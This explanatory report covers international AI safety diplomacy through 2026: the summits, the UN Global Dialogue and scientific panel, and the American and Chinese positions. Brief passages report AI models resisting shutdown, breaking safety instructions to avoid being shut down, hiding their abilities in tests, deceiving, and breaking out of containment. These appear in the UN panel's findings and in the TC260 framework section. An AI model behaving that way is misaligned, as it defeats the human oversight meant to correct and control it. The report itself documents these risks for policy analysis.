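# How governments see international AI safety diplomacy and what it does for their national strategies

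## The forums, the terms and how a government's view can be known

AI safety diplomacy consists of the talks, summits, declarations and institutions through which states deal with the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. It took shape in November 2023, when the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, brought ministers, company heads and researchers to Bletchley Park. Governments had discussed AI before then, mostly as a matter of ethics and economic policy. By autumn 2026 governments had held four summits, the United Nations had opened a forum to all its members, and the United States and China had each started its own grouping.

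Governments disagree about what international AI safety diplomacy is for. American officials have attacked parts of it, saying they slow innovation, while Chinese officials present it as a remedy for exclusion by rich countries. Many developing countries take part mainly to get technology and training.

### The technology

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. At Bletchley the term meant the generation after OpenAI's GPT-4, which newer systems have long since overtaken. American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading models, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), and most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess them.

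Compute means the chips and data centres used to train and run these models. The same panel put the American share of computing power among the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers at 75% and the Chinese share at 15%. Export controls are legal limits on selling a technology to foreign buyers, here mainly advanced AI chips. They are effective because a few countries control critical inputs to the chip supply chain.

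An open-weight model has trained parameters that anyone can download and run, and its developer cannot recall it after release. Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, describes an argument over such models among the Bletchley delegates. Wider access raises the chance of misuse, but it may also keep economic power from concentrating in a few companies.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot readily stop it. The UN panel found no reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems, and it cited laboratory tests in which models broke safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. Concern no longer rests on laboratory results alone. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) summarises a July 2026 discussion among policy specialists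 at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, where one participant pointed to a breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during OpenAI's tests of unreleased systems.

### Safety, security and governance

At Bletchley, "safety" meant testing advanced models and preventing grave accidents and misuse. "Security" usually refers to threats from hostile actors, such as hackers, terrorists and foreign states. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a few months later. President Trump's June 2026 executive order on frontier models shows what "security" now covers in the United States. According to Tanner and colleagues, developers may give the government up to 30 days of access before release, and the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal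 cybersecurity agency take the lead. The standards body that houses the renamed American institute is only consulted.

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security. A Chinese document on AI *anquan* may concern model failures, data protection, online content or political stability, and the translator has to pick an English word for all of them. In EU policy, "safety" is closely tied to product law and fundamental rights, because the AI Act places duties on the makers and users of high-risk systems.

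Governments disagree more sharply about "governance." CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, a commentary from another Washington think tank, describes the positions governments took at the UN in September 2025. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. Yet an American executive order two months earlier was meant to spread American governance models abroad along with American technology. Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese vice foreign minister, called for states to set norms and standards by consensus and condemned technological barriers, plainly referring to American export controls. Iraq, speaking for the G77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, asked for action on unequal infrastructure and skills. Two governments that both endorse "AI governance" may therefore agree on little about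 what it should involve.

### The forums

The table lists the main forums up to the end of 2026. The summits are by invitation, while the UN meeting is open to every member state.

| Forum | Date and host | Who may take part | Purpose | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley | November 2023; Britain | Invited governments, including China; companies, researchers, civil society | Risks of frontier models | No |
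| AI Seoul Summit | May 2024; South Korea with Britain | Invited governments and companies | Safety pledges by developers; innovation and inclusion | No; 16 companies made voluntary commitments |
| AI Action Summit, Paris | February 2025; France with India | Invited governments, companies, civil society | Growth, public benefit and wider access | No |
| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi | February 2026; India | Invited governments, companies, civil society | Use of AI for development | No |
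| Geneva AI Summit (planned) | 21–22 June 2027; Switzerland | Governments, international organisations, academia, companies, civil society | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | No treaty planned |
| Network of AI safety institutes | First met November 2024, San Francisco | State-backed testing bodies of member countries | Shared methods for testing advanced models | No |
| G7 Hiroshima AI Process | Since 2023; begun by Japan | G7 governments; developers that choose to report | Code of conduct and public reporting by developers | No |
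| UN Global Dialogue | Geneva, July 2026; New York, May 2027 | All UN member states; companies, academia, civil society | Exchange of views and practice on non-military AI | No |
| UN scientific panel | Three-year term from February 2026 | 40 experts serving in a personal capacity | Yearly assessment of the evidence | No; it may not prescribe policy |
| WAICO (World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization) | Founding agreement July 2026; China, in Shanghai | States that join; 29 signed | Cooperation on AI development and governance | Has a founding agreement; participants quoted by Tanner and colleagues saw no clear commitments |
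| Pax Silica | December 2025; United States | Partner governments; 24 signatories after June 2026 | Supply chains for chips, AI and critical minerals | No |
| US–China talks | First government meeting on AI in Geneva, May 2024; exchanges since | The two governments | Risks that concern both sides | No |

None of these forums requires a state to test, delay or restrict a frontier model. Csernatoni (2024), in *The AI Governance Arms Race*, calls the result summit pageantry, in which leaders gather and sign a declaration without legal force, and companies choose which promises to keep. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights and democracy, which is not in the table, is a binding treaty, but Csernatoni notes that it sets minimum standards and lacks strong enforcement mechanisms.

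Two scientific reports are easy to confuse because the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the work on both. The governments at Bletchley commissioned the first, whose latest edition is *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). That edition drew on over 100 experts, and 29 nations, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a member of its advisory panel. The second report comes from the UN panel, whose members the General Assembly appoints.

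### From safety to action to impact

The summit titles show a change of subject. Bletchley was about safety, and its lasting products were the British and American institutes and the scientific report. In Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to publish their risk and safety protocols, though the hosts had already added innovation and inclusion to the agenda alongside safety. France then called its meeting an "Action" summit, and India chose "Impact" for its own. Four months before the French summit, Csernatoni observed that the organisers were playing down safety in favour of economic growth, and CSIS later read the Paris declaration as part of a turn towards spreading the benefits of AI.

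Switzerland has dropped the qualifier from the summit's name and calls the 2027 meeting the Geneva AI Summit. BOOM's *Swiss President Announces Geneva As 2027 AI Impact Summit Host* reports that President Guy Parmelin, speaking in New Delhi, said the Geneva meeting would concentrate on international law. He also urged smaller nations to organise so that a few powers did not run AI governance alone. The plan the government published in August was broader. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) gives two priorities: prosperity for all, and trustworthy, responsible and safe use. The Swiss newspaper Blick's *Genève recevra le plus grand sommet mondial sur l'IA en 2027* reports that there will be no meeting of heads of state and government, in order to save money, and puts the budget at about 6 million francs. The United Arab Emirates is to host in 2028.

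The summits' priorities changed less than their titles suggest. Cuéllar recorded that some delegates at Bletchley wanted more attention to bias, disinformation and lost jobs, and that others wanted developing countries to share in the gains. Those demands were present from the start and later took priority. Work on severe risks also continued elsewhere, in the international report and then at the UN. A host picks a title partly to attract guests, so the change from safety to action to impact is better evidence of what hosts could gather support for than of what governments privately fear.

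### The UN mandate and the July 2026 session

The UN process began with an expert advisory body. In September 2024, it proposed a scientific panel modelled on existing UN assessments of climate change and atomic radiation. Member states accepted the proposal the same month in the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. After negotiations led by Spain and Costa Rica, the General Assembly adopted resolution A/RES/79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025.

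The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) created both the Global Dialogue and the panel, and limited them to non-military AI. The Dialogue meets once a year for up to two days, and its two co-chairs write a summary at the end. Its subjects include safe systems, human rights, human oversight, capacity gaps and open-source software. It cannot make rules. Around the second session, the co-chairs are to consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities, which is the closest the process comes to a negotiation. Those understandings will feed into a review of the Compact, at which the Assembly may decide whether the Dialogue and the panel continue. The Assembly asked the UN secretariat to support the Dialogue and the panel within existing resources and invited voluntary contributions.

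The Secretary-General recommends 40 people for the panel after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. There were more than 2,600 candidates, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), a press release from the UN's telecommunications agency. The Assembly voted on the appointments in February 2026, although it had adopted the resolution without a vote.

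The Dialogue first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 member states attended, but the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* page counts delegations from 163 countries. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, over 60 ministers came. The United States took part at working level, with a White House adviser who spoke about adoption and economic growth.

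The organisers had collected more than 1,500 written submissions over six months of preparation. Most groups put safety first, but governments alone put capacity-building first, meaning help with the skills, compute and institutions to use and govern AI. Because developing countries form the majority of UN members, this ranking shows what a forum open to all governments will spend its time on, but not the priorities of the states that build frontier models. The co-chairs' list of emerging agreement, which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces, has four entries, none of them on loss of control: the promise of AI for development, the divides in infrastructure and skills, human rights and the protection of children, and the need for cooperation.

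The panel had warned about loss of control a week earlier. At a United Nations briefing on 1 July, a reporter asked Bengio and his co-chair, the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa, why they had not recommended an international body to examine models before release. Bengio answered that policy recommendations would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to supply evidence. Ressa said this restraint made the report usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila. They had little choice, since the resolution calls for "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" reports. The panel therefore describes the danger but leaves remedies to the Dialogue, which can discuss them but cannot adopt them. The Dialogue next meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027.

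### What counts as evidence of a government's view

Official statements show what a government wants others to hear, and they are most useful for detecting change. Washington endorsed the OECD's AI principles in 2019 and led a General Assembly resolution on AI in 2024, so Kratsios's 2025 speech marked a change in position. Statements are less reliable evidence of motive. CSIS judges that Beijing supports UN governance to weaken American leadership and win goodwill. That may well be right, but it is an inference by American analysts, and no Chinese official has said it.

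Signatures and votes put a government's position on record, but they are often weak evidence of support. A government that signs a non-binding declaration is seen to take part and gives up almost nothing. Refusing usually isolates a government, so the American decision not to sign in Paris is more informative than most of the signatures. Adoption without a vote is even weaker evidence of support than a signature. The resolution on the Dialogue passed that way in August 2025, and within a month the United States was denouncing global governance of AI. States also sign for reasons that are not in the text. According to participants at the Brookings discussion, many Pax Silica signatories wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models after Washington held up the release of Fable 5, a model from the American company Anthropic.

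Spending and controls are harder to fake. A chip export ban loses sales for the state's own companies, and a testing institute needs staff and money every year. A government that accepts such costs cares about something, but its motive may remain unclear. The same export ban can serve to keep a dangerous capability from a rival or simply to keep the rival behind. Budgets can also mislead in small ways. The modest sum for Geneva may reflect Swiss thrift as much as doubts about summits.

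Experts can discuss questions that diplomats avoid, such as whether officials believe a rival's warnings, but Chinese scholars do not speak for their government. Some advise ministries or work in state institutes, and their articles can show which arguments are circulating near policymakers, but a foreign reader often cannot tell advice from personal opinion. Political limits on publishing also reduce open dissent, so agreement among Chinese authors means less than it would if critics could publish freely. The same caution applies to the UN panel. It includes two Chinese members, two Americans and a Russian, but all serve in a personal capacity, and their broad agreement with its findings does not commit their governments.

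Outside analysts' accounts also have limits. Brookings lists Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft among its donors, but says they do not influence its findings. Specialists in Chinese policy at its July discussion disagreed about whether officials in Beijing already take catastrophic risk seriously or would do so only if they saw evidence of human-level AI.

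## The United States: opposition to global rules and promotion of American technology

The Trump administration rejects international rules for AI and offers other countries American technology instead. Its officials made this case in six speeches between February 2025 and November 2026. They argued that central control would slow the spread of AI, protect dominant companies and help China catch up, and that each country should decide for itself how to govern AI.

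### The speeches

Vice President JD Vance set the direction at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025, when he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not "AI safety". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025), a law firm's summary, lists four aims: make American AI the world's standard, avoid excessive regulation, keep ideological bias out of AI and ensure that its growth benefits workers. According to The Washington Times (2025), Vance said "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety" but by reliable power plants and chip factories. Associated Press (2025) described the speech as a rebuke to European regulation and noted that more than 60 nations signed a joint statement but the United States did not.

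Vance said that safety concerns would not all "go out the window", as *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (Hodges, 2025), a sympathetic opinion article, reports. He also cautioned governments against coordinating on AI with "hostile foreign adversaries", according to *'Deregulatory flavor'* (Stancy, 2025).

Kratsios, the White House science director, rejected "global governance" in September 2025 at a Security Council debate that South Korea had convened. According to CSIS, he called existential risk an "ideological fixation" and grouped it with social equity and climate "catastrophism". Much of the American position rests on this view, because a government that thinks the gravest risks are imaginary has little reason to accept common rules against them.

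He gave the fullest version in New Delhi five months later. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, began by arguing that the gains from AI come from using it. He said that policies built around speculative risks discourage competition, entrench incumbents and shut developing countries out of the AI economy. He also warned that officials who centralise control over AI in the name of safety may use it for tyranny. He compared AI to nuclear power, which he said the world had failed for decades to develop as a source of abundance. He concluded that governance "must be local" because it has to serve the needs of particular people.

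Kratsios supported some regulation within the United States. He wanted rules for particular sectors and uses, and a national framework to protect children, intellectual property and free expression. He called public trust one of the two main limits on domestic AI adoption and said that earning it required safeguards.

Kratsios's claim about incumbents is the weakest part of his argument. Compliance costs burden small companies more than large ones, but so do computing costs. He said in the same speech that the four largest American AI companies planned to spend nearly $700 billion on infrastructure in 2026, an amount few newcomers could match under any rules. The nuclear comparison is also incomplete, since many countries run civil reactors under international inspection.

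In Delhi, Kratsios accused the UN Global Dialogue of keeping up a "general atmosphere of fear". Tanner and colleagues report that he still sent an adviser, Katie Strickland, to its July session, where she spoke of deploying AI in ways that preserve liberty. This let Washington put its case to the other delegations without sending a minister.

President Trump was blunter at the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026, saying that his country "totally rejects" a global scheme to control AI. According to Gulf News' *Trump at UN opposes global AI rules, calls them 'globalist scheme'*, leaders of more than 20 countries had just called for binding safety measures on advanced AI, though neither the United States nor China had signed the call. Trump likened warnings about AI to warnings about climate change and announced that the government would now call the technology "super intelligence", or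 SI, because he said "artificial" made it sound fake.

He did leave room for intervention at home. *Trump* (2026), from the conservative news site RedState, reproduces passages in which he promised to watch the technology closely through the Department of Justice, which he said had already acted on the subject. He added that other law enforcement bodies could "rein things in" if necessary. He wanted American authorities to deal with harm under American law, without foreign involvement. Moments later he promised to encourage super intelligence and not to rein it in, so it is largely unclear from the speech when the government would step in.

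Trump repeated the position on 19 November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen. News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026) quotes him as opposing "any form of globalist regulation" and calling AI "almost completely good" but with "some bad elements" that needed careful management. According to China's foreign ministry, Trump also called for cooperation on super intelligence in his exchange with President Xi Jinping, but EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the ministry's account mentions no specific mechanism.

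Trump's recurring reason for opposing global AI rules is competition with China. He has warned that wide-reaching international governance could hold the United States back in that race, as Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation’ of AI’* (2026) reports. The effect would depend on the rules. Rules that slowed both countries equally would leave the American lead roughly unchanged. A cap on capability would shrink the lead, because the country behind could keep advancing until it reached the cap. Rules that China evaded or helped to write in its own favour would also shrink it. In its speeches, the administration does not distinguish between these cases and treats every form of global regulation as a threat to the lead.

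### Exports as an alternative to rules

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 sets out the strategy behind the speeches. One of its three pillars is American leadership in international AI diplomacy and security, so the administration does not oppose all diplomacy on AI. The plan supports "likeminded nations working together" to develop AI, as quoted in Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). But it says that too many international efforts have promoted burdensome regulation and vague codes of conduct, or have come under the influence of Chinese companies that want to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.

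In the same month Trump ordered a programme to export the American AI stack, meaning the chips, data centres, models and applications that an AI service needs. According to CSIS, he sought to spread American standards and governance models and so maintain American dominance in technology. The administration had already repealed Biden's "diffusion framework" for chip exports, which Kratsios said had put partners such as India in a second tier. American companies have a large foreign market to defend. Kratsios told the Delhi summit that a billion people used the leading American AI platforms, more than three quarters of them outside the United States.

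The US government presents these exports as a route to sovereignty. In Delhi, Kratsios defined "real AI sovereignty" as "owning and using best-in-class technology for the benefit of your people". He said the AI stack is too complex for any country to realistically be completely self-sufficient. In his view, a government should buy the best parts now, keep its sensitive data at home and let its own companies build on the imported systems. American companies would build the data centres, and the buyer would own them.

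Under this definition, a country can be sovereign while relying heavily on American suppliers. The definition has some merit, since a country that waits until it can make its own advanced chips may go without useful AI for many years. But a government that owns a data centre still depends on others for replacement chips and new models, as became clear in 2026 when Washington suspended foreign access to some American models.

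In Delhi, the administration announced most of its offer to partners. The table draws on Kratsios's speech, the accompanying White House release *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026), and Tanner and colleagues' account of Pax Silica funding.

| Offer | American body in charge | What partners get | Sum announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Champions Initiative | Commerce Department | A place for their leading AI companies in American export packages | None |
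| Tech Prosperity Corps | Peace Corps | Technically skilled volunteers to help run AI in public services | None |
| Fund at the World Bank | Treasury | Help in overcoming barriers to adoption | None |
| New financing programmes | Export-Import Bank, International Development Finance Corporation and other agencies | Finance for importing American AI | None |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Shared technical standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own | None |
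| Pax Silica grants | State Department | A system for tracking and speeding up shipments of chips, AI equipment and critical minerals | Three agreements of $1 million to $50 million |

Kratsios said that developing countries faced two extra barriers to adoption, a lack of finance and a lack of technical skill. Several of these offers directly address those barriers, but neither his speech nor the White House release gave a figure for any of the financing programmes. The only published range is for the Pax Silica grants, and three awards at the top of that range would total $150 million. The government repurposed money for these grants from the CHIPS Act, an earlier law to support the semiconductor industry. They pay for a tracking platform that starts with Panama's ports and customs, and would not buy computing power for developing countries.

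### Pax Silica and the June 2026 statement

Pax Silica began on 12 December 2025 with a declaration on supply chains. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* reports that the State Department describes it as American AI diplomacy at its best, building coalitions, shaping markets and advancing national interests. The stated aim is partly commercial and partly strategic. Reliable supplies of minerals and equipment support American production, and partners who coordinate with Washington become harder for a rival to pressure.

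At a second summit in June 2026, the State Department added a text on regulation, the Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership. Thirty-five governments signed it, including the United States. Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes it as an affirmation of shared understanding on innovation and cooperation. The signatories favoured pro-growth policies over strict regulation, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Middle East AI News' *Bahrain, Qatar and UAE sign Pax Silica Summit joint statement* (2026) reports that the governments agreed to research energy infrastructure and critical minerals together, ease the flow of venture capital across borders, widen access to compute and explore joint exports of AI stacks to other countries.

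The supply-chain declaration and the statement on regulation are separate texts, and a government can support the first without agreeing with the second. When the European Union signed the declaration, the European Commission cited resilient supply chains, coordination with trusted partners and new business for European firms as its reasons in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). A government that wants stricter AI rules than Washington does could join for the same reasons.

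Critics have called Pax Silica non-binding, unfocused, centred on the United States and inconsistent in its choice of members, since Canada and Mexico are outside it. Bean lists these criticisms in *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* but still supports the grouping. The Pax Silica declaration has no more legal force than a summit communiqué, which is awkward for Washington because American officials dismiss some international efforts as "purely symbolic". However, access to American technology and investment gives members a material reason to stay.

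### The Biden administration's approach

President Joe Biden's officials treated leadership on safety as a source of influence. A country that wrote the first tests and principles could expect others to build on them. Officials rarely said this, so the evidence is mostly in what they did. The Carnegie Endowment, introducing a talk by Biden's science adviser (Prabhakar 2023), described Biden's executive order of autumn 2023 as an attempt to manage AI's risks and support international efforts to govern it. The administration also set up an AI safety institute, brought similar bodies together in San Francisco and led the UN General Assembly's 2024 resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. CDT, an American digital-rights group, recalls that the State Department briefed senior diplomats from 90 countries days before the Assembly adopted the resolution, and that Secretary of State Antony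 Blinken spoke to them.

Biden also dealt with China directly. After he met Xi in November 2023, officials from the White House and the State and Commerce departments took part in the Geneva talks of May 2024 (White House, 2024). In November 2024 the two presidents agreed to avoid giving AI control of nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) considers this agreement the most significant of the process's modest results.

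That record gives some support to Trump's officials when they call safety diplomacy symbolic. Biden's approach won broad agreement on principles but few commitments that constrained anyone. It also left useful institutions, and Trump kept one of the most important, the safety institute, now renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI still tests models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers under voluntary agreements with developers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, traces this testing to the Biden administration.

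Biden and Trump both wanted to keep the American lead in AI and to have other countries follow American practice. Biden pursued this through principles, testing institutes and limits on chip exports, while Trump relies on sales and investment and treats the UN as an obstacle. The government's relationship with American developers has also changed. In June 2026 Trump replaced Biden's memorandum on AI in national security. Tanner and colleagues note that the new memorandum requires agencies to end contracts with AI companies that repeatedly limit how the government uses their products.

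### Disagreement in Washington

In 2026 the United States moved towards AI safety in its domestic policy but not in its speeches abroad. In April Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The announcement alarmed officials and led the White House to reverse course and back some safety measures, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

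Trump signed the resulting Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Besides the 30 days of early access, it sets up a classified process for deciding which frontier models the voluntary framework covers. The National Security Agency runs classified benchmarks, and the Treasury sets up a clearinghouse for companies and critical infrastructure operators to coordinate repairs to software weaknesses. The order rules out any reading that would create mandatory licences or permits.

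Officials had fought over the text for weeks. A draft that the White House dropped in May allowed 90 days for review. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* calls the testing in that draft mandatory. Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, a law firm's analysis, mentions only the longer review period, and attributes the cut to worries in the White House and industry that it could lead to federal regulation. The shortening of the review period is therefore well supported, but there is less evidence that the draft made testing mandatory.

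CAISI had announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI the month before the order, so another law firm, Ropes & Gray (2026), overstates the order's novelty in calling it the administration's first direct engagement with the evaluation of frontier models before release. The order did give the task to more powerful agencies. Tanner and colleagues add that the order states no purpose for the 30 days beyond deciding whether the framework covers a model, and that its connection to CAISI's testing is unclear. How much the order improves safety will depend on whether companies grant the agencies access and what the agencies do with it.

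Some officials are more open to foreign cooperation than Trump's speeches suggest. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who leads Pax Silica, said at the beginning of June that the administration was "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance". But Nextgov reports that he thought working with other countries could help with cyber threats, risks to physical infrastructure and deepfakes, and said the administration had not yet decided on its approach. Later that month, the G7 leaders promised to coordinate more closely on the risks and opportunities of advanced AI. According to techpartner.news' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI* (2026), they asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess how frontier models affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, and discussed a "trusted partners" scheme for foreign access to American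 models.

Congress has not given the administration the national framework it wants. In 2025 the Senate struck a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a large budget bill, and a House member then proposed a temporary moratorium, as Common Dreams recounts. In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a legislative framework that would override burdensome state laws, but it had not become law when CPO Magazine covered the June order. The administration tells other countries that AI governance must be local while it tries to take much of that governance away from its own states. A defender could answer that the nation is the right level because fifty sets of state rules would slow companies down, though governments that favour international rules make much the same argument about nearly two hundred sets of national rules.

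Trump wants to protect the AI industry, but Mint's *‘Russia hoax’! Trump rejects ‘globalist scheme’ to control AI at UNGA speech* observes that many leading AI programmers and executives have given the warnings of catastrophic risk that he mocked at the UN. Policy specialists who share his aim of American leadership also disagree about how to achieve it. *Allies and partners* (Scott and Pan, 2026), written for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, calls for coalitions, compatible standards and shared public institutions to promote both innovation and democratic values. R Street Institute's *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, by contrast, praises Vance for rejecting European-style precautionary regulation.

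### Voluntary cooperation and governance

An obvious objection is that the United States practises a form of the global governance it condemns. It endorsed the Delhi Declaration, the non-binding statement of the February 2026 summit, although Kratsios rejected global governance at the same summit. It also persuaded 34 other governments to sign a statement on how to regulate AI. Its export order is meant to spread American standards and governance models, and its standards agency is drafting rules for AI agents that it hopes others will use.

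The administration replies that voluntary cooperation is not governance. Nobody can enforce the June statement, and a country that dislikes American technology can buy from another supplier. Kratsios said in Delhi that the United States wanted to win "on the merits" without imposing global standards or locking customers in. Helberg similarly distinguished coordination on particular harms, which he was willing to consider, from supranational bodies that govern.

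The distinction is real, but it does not explain the administration's hostility to the UN, because the Global Dialogue cannot make rules either and so is not governance by the administration's own test. The Global Dialogue and Pax Silica differ in who leads them. Developing countries have a majority at the UN and China has strong influence there, while the State Department organises Pax Silica and invites its members. Washington may also expect UN discussions to lead to obligations later, which is a reasonable fear about an open-ended process. Either way, US behaviour fits opposition to institutions the United States does not lead better than it fits opposition to common standards.

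Voluntary adoption can be hard to reverse. A ministry that has trained its staff and built its services on one supplier's chips and models will find it expensive to switch, even if no treaty requires it to stay. Standards that countries first adopt as a commercial choice can then become binding in practice, and those countries may have had no part in writing them.

The policy carries a risk for the United States as well. After Kratsios's first UN speech, Axios (2025) warned that if there is an AI disaster, the country may not be part of any global agreement on how to deal with it. Helberg's coordination on "real-world harms" could partly fill that gap, but in June 2026 the administration was still deciding whether to pursue it.

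## China: support for UN-centred governance and suspicion of American motives

The Chinese government wants states to negotiate international rules for AI through the United Nations. It offers developing countries training and technology, and it objects to American limits on chip exports. Chinese experts mostly favour talks with Washington about dangerous AI, though many suspect that Washington wants them in order to hold China back.

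### The official position since 2023

China published its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, a few weeks before the Bletchley summit. The initiative, which China (2025) later submitted to a UN commission on science and technology, gives development and security equal weight. MIRI, an American group that warns of human extinction from AI, quotes the initiative's support for UN discussions on "an international institution to govern AI" in its collection of Chinese statements, *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026), by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards policy, highlights the initiative's principles of respecting national sovereignty in the use of AI and developing AI as a global public good.

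Chinese diplomats were talking about control over AI before the initiative. In July 2023 Zhang Jun, then China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council that AI must not become "a runaway wild horse" and that people must keep the ability to stop it. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned at Davos in January 2025 that reckless competition between countries would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious threat that people ignore. MIRI collected these remarks to show that China is willing to cooperate, but it is hard to tell from them how much the concern influences Chinese policy.

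China followed with an Action Plan, released at a conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published by the state news agency Xinhua, calls AI an international public good. At the conference, Premier Li Qiang asked for a global framework with broad consensus as soon as possible.

President Xi Jinping gave the fullest version at the same conference a year later, on 17 July 2026. *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026) began with economic growth, open-source technology and the use of AI across industry. Xi then asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI "always under human control", and said that AI should not damage the diversity of civilisations. On governance, he wanted states to recognise the UN's important role, coordinate their rules and technical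 standards, and help the Global South so that AI would not create "new historical injustice".

Some of this language came from domestic policy. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) records that the Politburo, one of the Communist Party's top leadership bodies, listed monitoring, risk warning and emergency response after a study session on AI in April 2025. Xi was therefore recommending to other countries a system his party had already said it would build at home.

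Alongside his call for human control, Xi urged states to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. The Chinese verb he used, *fanhua*, means to apply an idea too widely. He named no country, but an Associated Press report in Fortune (2026) connects the phrase with American-led restrictions that have kept some of the world's most advanced technology from China. Chinese officials had made the same objection at the Geneva talks in May 2024. According to Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, an essay by a participant in unofficial exchanges between the two countries, the Americans raised the misuse of AI while the Chinese concentrated on the restrictions. Chinese negotiators are therefore likely to bring up chip restrictions even if the Americans want to discuss only dangerous models.

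China also defines security broadly. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to assess safety, and Singer and colleagues write that these assessments mainly serve to prevent politically sensitive content. Beijing may also restrict its own exports. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a set of expert comments on Xi's speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the German think tank Mercator Institute for China Studies cites media reports of possible limits on foreign access to Chinese open-source models. She cannot tell whether the motive is safety or fear of leaking know-how.

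### What "controllable" and "loss of control" cover

China's official position on AI safety relies on two words, *kekong* (controllable) and *shikong* (loss of control). Chinese leaders regularly pair *kekong* with *anquan*, which means both safety and security. *Kekong* and *shikong* have a wider meaning in Chinese usage than AI researchers give the English terms, so readers of a translation may interpret them too narrowly.

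Arcesati explains in DigiChina that Chinese AI policy has for years used the word "controllable" in several senses. It can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. In the last sense, a system can be uncontrollable simply because a foreign company supplies it. A Chinese promise to keep AI controllable may therefore involve censorship or replacing American chips, neither of which reduces the chance that a model will act against its operators' instructions.

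"Loss of control" is closer to the international meaning. Arcesati believes the Shanghai speech was Xi's first known mention of the risk in connection with AI specifically, though he had raised it in January at a Politburo session on future technologies in general. She reads the phrase as referring to the danger of AI systems going wrong. Xi also distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, which she thinks may show concern about flaws in model design. But she is not convinced that Chinese leaders share the worry about systems whose aims conflict with human ones. The day before the speech, the party's leading theory journal published an essay that suggested a broader idea, in which human control includes preserving human judgement and power in a society full of AI.

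Chinese technical specialists use the term more narrowly. At the 2025 Shanghai conference, Zheng Nanning, who had briefed the Politburo on AI that April, warned that people could lose control of AI that repeatedly improves itself, according to the *Special Edition* of AI Safety in China, a newsletter by the Beijing-based organisation Concordia AI. In September 2026 TC260, the main Chinese standards body for cybersecurity and AI, described the same danger in its AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0. MIRI notes that the framework lists disobedience and deception by models among the risks, and covers industry reports of models that resisted shutdown, hid their abilities in tests or broke out of containment.

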